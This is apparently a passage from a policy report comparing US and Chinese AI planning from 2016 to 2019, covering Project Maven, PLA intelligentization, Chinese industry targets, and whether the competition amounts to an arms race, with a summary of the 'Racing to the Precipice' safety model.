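Zeng's main evidence is that 14 provinces had announced 20 AI plans by the end of 2016, and all 14 issued more after July 2017. Zeng thinks many of the later plans were the earlier ones renamed, which let provinces collect central support for what they were already doing. The provinces also competed hard for the same companies and researchers, offering tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies.

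Local targets for 2020 show little coordination. Eleven of the 31 provinces and cities set targets for their core AI industries totaling 344 billion yuan, while the target for the whole country was 150 billion. Shanghai's target of 100 billion and Sichuan's of 50 billion would have been enough to meet the national target.

This is strong evidence against a single coordinated programme, but weaker evidence that the policy began with local governments. One of Zeng's examples of an early local plan is Guangdong's programme for "intelligent manufacturing" of February 2016, and the oldest plans in the literature Zeng cites date from 2009, so these early plans include a good deal of general industrial policy. Guangdong's programme also followed Made in China 2025, the central government's plan of May 2015 for advanced manufacturing. Ding traces the central government's support for frontier technology,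 including its megaprojects, to a science plan of 2006. Provinces may have acted on AI before the State Council did, but Beijing had already chosen the direction. The provinces' inflated targets also suggest that they were following Beijing's lead, because officials who promise far more than Beijing asked for are trying to please it, even though they are ignoring the plan's figures.

Forsyth, in *Book Review*, reaches a similar verdict on Zeng's book-length version of the argument. Forsyth finds strong evidence that China's AI policies have many sides, but is less persuaded that they lack unity. Ding (2023), in *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, contrasts China's approach to AI with its usual industrial policy, which stresses self-sufficiency, a few favoured companies and military demand. For AI, the government relied more on open-source software,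 a larger number of companies and commercial markets.

"Umbrella" is therefore the better description of how the civilian plan worked, though the central government chose what the plan covered. Local officials' motives are also a poor guide to those of the national leadership. A mayor who wanted a new technology park could be indifferent to global competition even if it preoccupied Xi Jinping, China's president and the party's general secretary. Xi's own statements are better evidence of the leadership's view than the behaviour of the provinces.

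### The Politburo session of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Communist Party. The Politburo holds such sessions roughly every six weeks, according to CSET. At each one, an outside expert lectures on a single subject and Xi gives a speech about it. The Politburo did not hold a second session on AI until April 2025.

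Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the leaders their 2018 lecture on AI. He was already involved in the policy as a member of the expert committee advising on the 2017 plan, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

Xi called AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He wanted China to be in the front ranks of AI theory and to hold the "high ground" in core technologies. He also told the Politburo to pay attention to the country's shortcomings and ensure that critical technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". CNAS took the speech as confirmation that China's leaders wanted both to lead the world in AI and to depend less on foreign suppliers. Both aims were already in the 2017 plan and Made in China 2025, but the speech added Xi's personal authority, which matters a great deal in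 a system where officials look to their superiors for direction.

Zeng's economic reading also cannot fully explain the "handhold" passage, which Zeng quotes and accepts as showing a mindset of great-power competition. The Politburo was discussing AI as a source of national power, however the provinces were spending the money.

### Military intelligentization

The State Council made military-civilian integration one of the main tasks in its 2017 plan. It wanted AI to support command decisions, military simulation and equipment, and it wanted research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to exchange technology. In October 2017, Xi told the Communist Party's 19th Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The congress meets every five years and sets the party's general direction, so an idea that military theorists had been discussing became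 official policy.

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into stages. A mechanised force relies on vehicles, ships and aircraft. An "informatized" force connects them through sensors and networks, and an "intelligentized" force adds AI throughout. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, emphasises that "intelligentized" means more than putting AI into weapons. A scholar at China's National University of Defense Technology applied the term to an entire system of people, equipment and ways of fighting. Building such a system would require new theories of war, new training and new infrastructure, as well as new machines.

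The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divided its AI work among several bodies. The Central Military Commission, the party organ that commands the PLA, has a Science and Technology Commission that leads on innovation and an equipment department that created a group of AI experts to guide weapons development. According to CNAS, the defence ministry established two research centres in Beijing in early 2018, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, and each soon had more than 100 research staff.

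The PLA saw AI as a chance to skip a stage of military development. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the Science and Technology Commission, called intelligentization "a rare strategic opportunity" for China to leapfrog. A Chinese think-tank scholar told CNAS that he expected the United States to keep spending heavily on aircraft carriers and other mature systems, while China, with less to protect, could invest in cheaper AI-based weapons that made those systems vulnerable. CNAS gives the example of long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten an American carrier group. But CNAS also points out that the PLA has old weapons and institutional interests of its own to defend, even if fewer than the Pentagon has, which weakens the argument.

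Some Chinese officers saw a danger that the same change could leave China permanently behind. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, quotes Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, who wrote in 2016 that a country could catch up in mechanisation by buying new equipment, and in informatization by building up gradually. With intelligentization, he wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Doubters were rare in the sample. Two of them, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of what AI could do would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

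The policy reached a foreign audience in July 2019 through a defence white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The white paper said that war was evolving faster towards its informatized form and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. The previous white paper, in 2015, had applied "intelligent" only to weapons, which it said were also becoming precise, stealthy and unmanned, and not to warfare itself. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, singled out the 2019 sentence as a hint that the PLA was becoming aware of a new form of warfare.

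The wording still puts that war in the future, and the PLA was still developing the equipment for it. Around the time of the white paper, the Hoover Institution found that most of the relevant Chinese systems were still in research, development or experiment. The most visible were drone swarms. A state-owned electronics company flew 200 drones together in May 2018, but outsiders could not tell from such displays how autonomous the drones were.

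## What were the planned systems meant to do?

Most of the systems both governments planned to build, like the drone swarms China displayed in these years, were meant for a particular task. Officials wanted machines that could, for example, find vehicles in video or signs of disease in medical scans faster or more cheaply than people.

The lists of intended uses are the better evidence of what the planned systems were meant to do, because they show what officials expected from their spending. Official definitions of AI are too broad to show this clearly. The public summary of the Department of Defense's AI strategy, for example, defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which covers both spam filters and AGI.

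### The Pentagon's four areas

The Department of Defense gave four examples of areas in which it would apply AI:

- **Situational awareness and decision-making.** Software would pick useful information out of raw data such as aerial images. It would also generate possible courses of action, from which a commander would choose.
- **Safety of equipment.** Systems aboard aircraft, ships and vehicles would warn their operators of hidden dangers.
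- **Predictive maintenance and supply.** Software would use data on the condition of equipment to predict when critical parts would fail, and would help decide how many spares to stock.
- **Business processes.** Software would take over repetitive office work under human supervision.

The Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, were already developing prototype maintenance systems for equipment such as the E-3 radar aircraft, the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Bradley armoured vehicle.

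The department promised to favour systems that relieved its staff of "tedious cognitive or physical tasks". It expected this to free them for reasoning and judgment, where it still considered people critical. Because it reserved those two abilities for people, it probably did not expect AGI within its planning period.

The four areas are only examples, and none of them is a weapon. The classified strategy may list weapons, but a missile that recognises ships is still narrow AI, just like software that predicts engine failures.

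American intelligence agencies expected the same kind of AI to spread abroad. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, presented their annual Worldwide Threat Assessment to the Senate in January 2019, two weeks before the Pentagon released its summary. Coats judged that the global race in AI would probably speed up the development of "highly capable, application-specific AI systems" that mattered for national security. "Application-specific" closely matches the National Science and Technology Council's definition of narrow AI. Coats also warned that advanced AI systems could interact unexpectedly and cause surprise on the battlefield, a danger that does not depend on AGI.

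### How Project Maven worked

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme of the period, was deliberately narrow. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, founded it in April 2017 with a team of six led by Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to look for a "narrowly defined, data-intensive problem" in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous.

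Drone video fitted that advice. A single drone could produce many terabytes of data a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

Maven's software had to find objects in moving images, sort them into types and alert an analyst. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, an official account from 2017, reports that the team started with 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the war against Islamic State. People first had to label examples by hand. According to Allen, they had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and hoped to reach a million by the end of January. The examples had to cover many altitudes, camera angles and image resolutions, because the software had to work in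 all those conditions.

Engineers then used the labelled images to train neural networks. The Pentagon's ordinary computers were almost useless for this, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors. Analysts tried early versions and told the developers what went wrong. The first algorithms reached analysts on real missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding.

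According to the Department of Defense, Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Allen called the project's success "frankly incredible". It was quick and, at about $70 million, cheap for a defence programme. But Allen was writing in the month the software first went into use, and his article gives no figures for how often the software missed an object or raised a false alarm. He also warned that an opponent could fool such systems by changing an image in ways that people cannot see.

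The Pentagon planned to spend $221.2 million on Maven in fiscal 2020, according to its budget document *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*. That was more than twice the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's budget for 2019. Maven's stated purpose was still to process drone video.

### What became of Maven and the Joint AI Center

Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide most of Maven between its new AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and images, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform supplied by the software company Palantir that can show data from many sources on one map, track targets and recommend available weapons. In May 2024 Palantir received a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million,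 and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

Every regional command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, but he didn't say how many they would have struck without it. The system also supports logistics and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give accounts to authorised staff (Vincent 2026,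 *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

Maven is now much closer to the decision to attack than the system Cukor described. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that the military could in theory begin to target directly from the platform, instead of using it to propose targets for people to review. But the Pentagon and Palantir added functions and data sources over several years, so Maven's range in 2026 is not evidence that its founders were aiming at a general system in 2017.

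The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center lasted less than four years as a separate body. In December 2021 the deputy secretary of defence created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer, effective 1 February 2022, in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*. The new officer's organisation absorbed the centre and now oversees the Maven Smart System.

By November 2026 the Pentagon had renamed that organisation the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term does not mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. Stanley said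 that the office's existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

### China's civilian uses

The State Council's 2017 plan, in DigiChina's translation, lists many more uses than the Pentagon's strategy because it covers a whole economy rather than one department. Factories would connect their machines and use the data from them to control production and diagnose faults remotely. In hospitals, robots would work alongside surgeons, and software would interpret scans, classify diseased tissue and monitor for epidemics. Courts would use AI to gather evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents, and cities would use it to monitor their infrastructure, traffic and pollution.

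For public security, the State Council wanted software that could analyse video and identify people by their faces or other physical features. The police would use it in criminal investigations and counter-terrorism. The same part of the plan covers food safety and early warning of earthquakes and floods. The surveillance systems could greatly increase the state's power over its citizens and still be narrow AI, since a camera network can track someone through a city without understanding anything the person does.

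The State Council's request for a "decision-making engine" is harder to classify. The engine was meant to help the government with complex social problems, policy assessment, risk warnings and emergencies. A single machine that did all of this well would need very broad abilities. But the plan set no performance target for it, and the State Council may have had in mind a collection of forecasting tools.

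### China's military uses

The plan lists only three military uses: command and decision-making, "military deduction" and defence equipment. "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for war-gaming, in which officers play out a conflict to test their plans.

Chinese military publications give more detail. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Kania (2017) found PLA research on unmanned vehicles, intelligence analysis, information warfare, war-gaming and support for commanders. This list resembled the Pentagon's, but the PLA seemed especially interested in war-gaming, training and command decisions, and paid less attention to logistics and predictive maintenance. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so war games may be especially valuable to officers with little experience of combat.

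The individual projects that Kania describes are narrow:

- The *Jinghai*, an unmanned boat designed at Shanghai University, could navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. It first sailed in the South China Sea in 2013.
- The speech-technology company iFlytek was apparently working with the PLA on a voice-recognition module.
- A PLA department used video technology from Hikvision, a surveillance company, to record and analyse training exercises.

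However, Kania's survey cannot show that the PLA had no interest in AGI, because she says she uses "AI" to mean narrow AI. The "singularity" in her title could also mislead, because in writing about AGI the word usually refers to runaway growth in machine intelligence. Some PLA thinkers used it for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Narrow systems could bring that about by detecting and attacking targets faster than officers could react.

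### The industry ministry's targets

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave the most exact description of what Chinese officials wanted. Its December 2017 action plan set targets for 2020 in eight groups of products: connected cars, service robots, drones, medical imaging, video identification, voice systems, translation and smart homes. The plan also covered sensors, chips and factories. The table lists some of the targets, as translated by DigiChina.

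| Product | Target for 2020 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Detect more than 95% of common diseases; false negatives below 1%; false positives below 5% | How often the system finds a disease, misses one, or reports one that isn't there |
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Detection above 97%; correct recognition above 90% | Whether the system notices a face, and whether it then identifies the right person |
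| Chinese speech | 96% average accuracy; above 92% from five metres; above 90% for the user's intention | Whether the system gets the words right, copes with distance, and works out what the speaker wants |
| Chinese–English translation | Accuracy above 85% in both directions | Quality of translation, though the ministry named no test |
| Consumer drones | Stabiliser precise to 0.005 degrees | How steadily the drone holds its camera |
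| Chips for training neural networks | 128 trillion operations a second; more than 1 trillion a second per watt | Speed of calculation, and speed for each unit of power |
| Digital workshops | Operating costs and product development time each down 20% | Commercial benefit to the factory |

The medical targets look inconsistent. A system that misses fewer than 1 percent of diseased patients must find more than 99 percent of them, which would make the 95 percent detection target pointless. The ministry may have been counting missed cases as a share of all scans. If 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a disease, a system that finds 95 of them misses five, or 0.5 percent of all scans. If it also reports disease in 5 percent of the 900 healthy patients, it raises 45 false alarms. Almost a third of its 140 positive results would be wrong, so a doctor would still have to check them.

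The two figures for faces describe successive steps. If the 90 percent applies to faces the system has already detected, it would correctly identify about 87 percent of the faces in a scene (0.97 × 0.90). In a crowd of 10,000 people, it would fail to detect or correctly identify about 1,300.

None of the ministry's numerical targets measures whether a system can apply what it learned in one task to another. A company could meet the translation target with software that cannot recognise a face. The ministry asked for robots capable of "autonomous learning" but set no figure for how much they should learn. The chip targets are the least specialised, because a faster chip can train a neural network for almost any purpose, including research on AGI.

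The industry ministry's plan is strong evidence of what Chinese officials wanted from companies but weaker evidence of what they wanted from laboratories, since one would expect an industry ministry to write about products. The State Council's plan also supported long-term research on brain-inspired intelligence, which models computing on the brain.

### The two lists compared

The American column below contains the Pentagon's four areas and Project Maven. The Chinese column combines the State Council's plan, the industry ministry's targets and Kania's findings on the PLA.

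| Use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | Objects in drone video | Faces in surveillance video; medical scans |
| Helping commanders | Options for a commander to choose from | Support for command decisions |
| War-gaming | Not among the four areas | Named in the 2017 plan; a PLA priority |
| Vehicles | Warnings to human operators | Self-driving cars; drones that avoid obstacles; unmanned boats |
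| Maintenance and production | Predicting failures in aircraft and armoured vehicles | Predicting faults in factory equipment; less PLA interest |
| Office and legal work | Repetitive business processes | Government services; reading court documents |
| Speech and translation | Not among the four areas | Numerical targets for accuracy |
| Public security | Outside the four areas | Video analysis, identification and policing |

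The gaps in the American column do not mean that the United States had no interest in those uses. American companies were developing speech recognition and translation without instructions from the Pentagon, and the 2016 White House report covered health care and criminal justice.

The lists overlap most in image analysis and support for commanders. They differ more in their intended users. The Pentagon planned for its own staff, while the State Council planned for factories, hospitals, courts and police forces as well as the PLA.

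### Were these systems below human level?

All of these systems were below human level in breadth. A court clerk can read a document, recognise a colleague and drive home, and neither government set a target for one machine that could do all three. But the machines were often meant to do their own tasks at least as well as people.

Before most of these plans existed, machines had outperformed people in the image-recognition contest that the White House report described. According to Kania, Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its software had surpassed people at recognizing spoken English. Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, replied that Baidu had done the same for Chinese in 2015.

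A high score on a test does not guarantee good results elsewhere. Maven's engineers could not simply apply a commercial image-recognition system to drone video, so they needed many labelled images of their own.

The State Council wanted machines that would surpass people at particular tasks. Its plan calls for "superhuman sensing" and for research on sensing "that exceeds human visual abilities", in DigiChina's translation. The industry ministry's targets for products were more modest. Its target for machine translation was 85 percent accuracy, which would not satisfy a professional translator, however the ministry meant to measure it.

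A system can also be useful when it is less accurate than a person. According to DefenseScoop, Stanley said the military had wanted AI for surveillance video because people who watch screens for 16 hours get tired and distracted and "miss things". Nobody had looked at most of the footage that American drones collected. Software could therefore find more targets than an alert analyst, even if it made more mistakes, because it could watch all of the footage.

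In other cases, speed matters most. In Work's example, a machine defending against sixty missiles at once must react faster than any human crew, but it might not be able to do anything else.

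## Did each government's plans drive the other's?

Officials in Beijing read the American AI reports of 2016, and people in Washington were soon arguing about the State Council's plan of July 2017. Each side's documents probably added to the other's sense of urgency. It is much harder to show that they changed what either government planned to build, because the public texts mention foreign efforts only in general terms and most claims of direct influence come from outside analysts.

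### How Beijing read the American reports

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in 2016, two in October and a third, on the economy, in December. When China's State Council released its own plan in July 2017, several American specialists saw it as a copy of the American reports. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an article in Foreign Policy, described it as a "copying of America's homework". Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan into English, said that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Her remark appears in Business Standard's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, a reprint of a New York Times report from February 2018.

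The wording of the Chinese plan supports a weaker claim, because the State Council referred only to "major developed countries", without naming any country or document. Ding found evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy in particular as a reference point, and offered two hypotheses. Chinese officials may have seen AI strategy as partly a contest between two countries, or the United States may have been able to shape China's approach. The Foreign Policy article described the second possibility as somewhat hopeful, because China might also copy American work on the risks of AI.

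The dates fit more than one explanation. China already had an AI plan for industry in May 2016, five months before the first White House report. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called AlphaGo's victory that March a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Yet the July 2016 list of megaprojects left AI out, and the government added it only after the White House reports. This sequence suggests the reports helped get AI added, though the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which proposed the AI project, may just have needed time to prepare it. The Jamestown Foundation cites both AlphaGo's victory and Chinese concern about the American agenda of late 2016.

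Much of the plan's content originated in China. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a collection of essays by the plan's translators, Rogier Creemers placed the plan in a long tradition of Chinese central planning. The American reports offered no model for its output targets or for its use of AI to maintain social stability. They may help explain why Beijing wrote a national AI plan when it did, but they explain little of its content.

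American trade restrictions had a clearer effect on Chinese plans than American reports did. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese electronics company ZTE from chips and other essential parts, which brought it close to bankruptcy. According to CNAS, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators in November 2018 that the ban "fully demonstrates" why China needs core technologies under its own control. Self-reliance was already Chinese policy, but the ban made it more urgent.

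### How Washington read the Chinese plan

Some people in Washington were worried about Chinese planning before the State Council's plan came out. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a brief published in June 2017 by the Wilson Center, a research institute, warned that China's centralised planning might challenge American leadership. It also called China a relative latecomer, short of skilled people.

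The State Council wrote of keeping pace with the most advanced countries, but when the plan appeared, Axios (2017) reported that China had declared it would catch up with the United States by 2020. The American reading was reasonable, but it turned a general aim into a challenge to one rival. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, later paraphrased China as promising to do "whatever it takes to surpass the United States", according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*.

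Specialists on China were mostly calmer. Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a Moon landing is one clear goal and the plan was closer to a wish list, with some phrases included only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought its drafters also had problems at home to solve, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population, and that it was an error to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise saw the plan as a signal to Chinese officials about the leadership's priorities, with few concrete steps. Kania, writing in the same collection as Creemers, disagreed in part. She pointed to the plan's detailed research agenda and significant funding, and thought China might overtake the United States.

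The next American strategies show little direct use of the plan. The Jamestown Foundation suggested that the National Security Strategy of December 2017 "perhaps" recognised that a new era had begun. But the Pentagon had been naming China as a military competitor since 2015, so the strategy can be explained without the plan. According to Business Standard, American AI experts were still complaining in February 2018 that the Trump White House had done little to follow up the Obama reports. The executive order, a year later, didn't name China. The Pentagon's strategy cited Chinese military investment, but the State Council's plan contains no military budget that officials could have used as a source.

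The US government responded sooner by trying to slow China down. Brookings lists tighter screening of Chinese investment, closer scrutiny of academic exchanges, tariffs and more prosecutions for economic espionage. Dean Garfield, who led a technology industry association, described the mood in Washington as "hysteria".

Companies also used the fear of losing an AI race for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates this fear in America to China's 2017 plan and argues that technology and defence companies then spread it. In 2017 Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, warned officials from the US intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting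 technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer's dating is a little too simple, since Work's speeches and the Wilson Center's brief came before the plan, but its examples show how quickly people began using the plan to argue their side in other disputes.

### What Chinese officials told Gregory Allen

Gregory Allen, the analyst who had written about Project Maven, gathered first-hand evidence of Chinese reactions for CNAS in the second half of 2018. He found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated, circulated and analysed American reports on AI, including those from think tanks. In September 2018 CAICT, the institute that measures China's AI industry, published a white paper on AI security with a section summarising a report Allen had co-written. He urged the US government to read Chinese documents as closely as Chinese officials read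 American ones.

Many of the officials he met worried about an arms race. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a conference in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". One official feared that states would be more willing to attack if they could send machines and risk no casualties. Others feared that AI systems would cause misunderstandings and accidental escalation. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately favoured something like arms control, but thought it would be unusually hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily". In April 2018, Defense One (2018) had similarly concluded that autonomous weapons would be hard to ban, because private companies were openly doing much of the research.

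Chinese officials had reasons to sound cooperative to a visiting American, and Allen notes that Fu is important in advancing China's interests with American think tanks. CAICT's white paper is harder to dismiss because it called on the Chinese government itself to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries".

China was developing autonomous weapons even though its officials had expressed concern about an arms race. Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms maker Norinco, told a forum in October 2018 that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting". That April, China had supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but it defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He took this as the strongest sign that the officials' concern might be insincere. He also noted that governments have often lamented arms races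 while taking part in them.

### Was it an arms race?

By the end of the decade, the phrase "AI arms race" was common in American politics. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) quote the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang as saying that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Yang cited China's data and research spending rather than weapons. Pascal and Hwang argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

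Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. It requires two roughly equal rivals to raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other, by more than 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with the usual 4 or 5 percent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might be roughly equal rivals, but not that they met the spending test. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have increased the whole budget by less than 1 percent.

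That estimate covers only one of the two countries. According to CNAS, China's military spending tripled between 2007 and 2017, which is growth of nearly 12 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. But most of that growth came before the State Council had an AI plan. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024. That increase of about 31 percent a year is arms-race speed, but new programmes often grow that fast from a small base, and Wallace's definition concerns military spending as a whole.

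Scharre also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses can leave everyone worse off. In May 2016, Work described such a case when he asked what the United States would do if its rivals let machines decide alone and the machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might then hand over more control to machines than it wanted to. Scharre concedes that this resembles what biologists call an arms race, in which predator and prey evolve to outrun each other.

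The two countries' AI industries were also closely tied. CNAS cites a Tsinghua University finding that more than half of China's AI papers were international joint publications. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, developed all its flight software in Palo Alto, California, and American parts made up nearly 35 percent of the cost of its components. Half of the ten largest employers of AI specialists in China were American companies, according to *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*. These ties gave both countries something to lose from a complete break, but they did not rule out hostility. The ban on ZTE showed that a country can exploit its rival's dependence on its parts.

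Talk of a race can do harm even if the race is not real. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat the rhetoric of a race and an actual race as separate risks. They argue that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals and competition between companies for a small pool of researchers. Scharre also warned in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the arms-race narrative was creating new risks. Some later evidence supports these warnings. Transformer reports that after the White House declared a race for global dominance in its 2025 AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the declaration made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

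"Security dilemma" describes the period from 2016 to 2019 more accurately than "arms race". Each government cited foreign progress to justify its own programme, but neither was spending on military AI at the rate an arms race would imply.

### Why general AI would change the competition

Countries gain from narrow AI mainly by using it widely over a long time. Scharre compares this process to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. The early adopters became much more powerful, but over sixty years and through many inventions. It is also hard for one country to lead everywhere in narrow AI. Creemers and colleagues point out that a company with the world's best Chinese-language system can't necessarily sell it in other languages, and that self-driving cars need detailed local maps. A country that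 adopts a narrow AI system a year late loses roughly a year of its benefits.

AGI could be different. If it sped up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it, and the second country to build AGI might gain very little. In an extreme version of this view, from a Lowy Institute commentary, the first mover's advantage is almost unlimited and the loser's position is fatal.

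Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that any lead would last, because knowledge about AI spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a rival model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI might produce a lasting lead, but only if progress became exponential. They doubt it would, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would remain scarce. Their doubt is reasonable given past experience, but people did most of the research in the past, so that experience may be a poor guide once AI does it.

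### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build AI that only the first team can win. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

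A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both begin with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where half of all victories end in disaster and raising the chance of winning by a percentage point is worth only 0.005. Neither team can then do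 better by changing its safety alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

In general, teams without information settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

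| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. The risk falls when *µ* is large, because skill then matters more than recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams or merging their projects.

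These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out timing, which may also be important. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later study of a race for AI supremacy, found that the time needed to achieve supremacy is crucial to how safely developers behave.

### Do the official plans fit the model?

The two governments' plans mostly don't fit the model, in which there is one prize and one team wins it once. China's State Council planned to keep pace with the leaders by 2020 and take first place by 2030, which makes sense only if the leader in 2020 can't end the contest. The State Council's hope of a "first-mover advantage" is closer to the model, but it measured its progress by industrial output. In Washington, Robert Work expected every competitor to get the technology, and the Pentagon wanted to adopt it faster than its competitors.

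The plans also showed far less than the maximum enmity. The State Council promised to "deepen international cooperation" on AI laws and rules, and the White House had encouraged cooperation in 2016, although its tone hardened under Trump. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to the case in which nobody knows any developer's capabilities, because the developers didn't know how hard AI would be to build. Both governments were in that position with AGI, but they could compare papers, patents and products in narrow AI.

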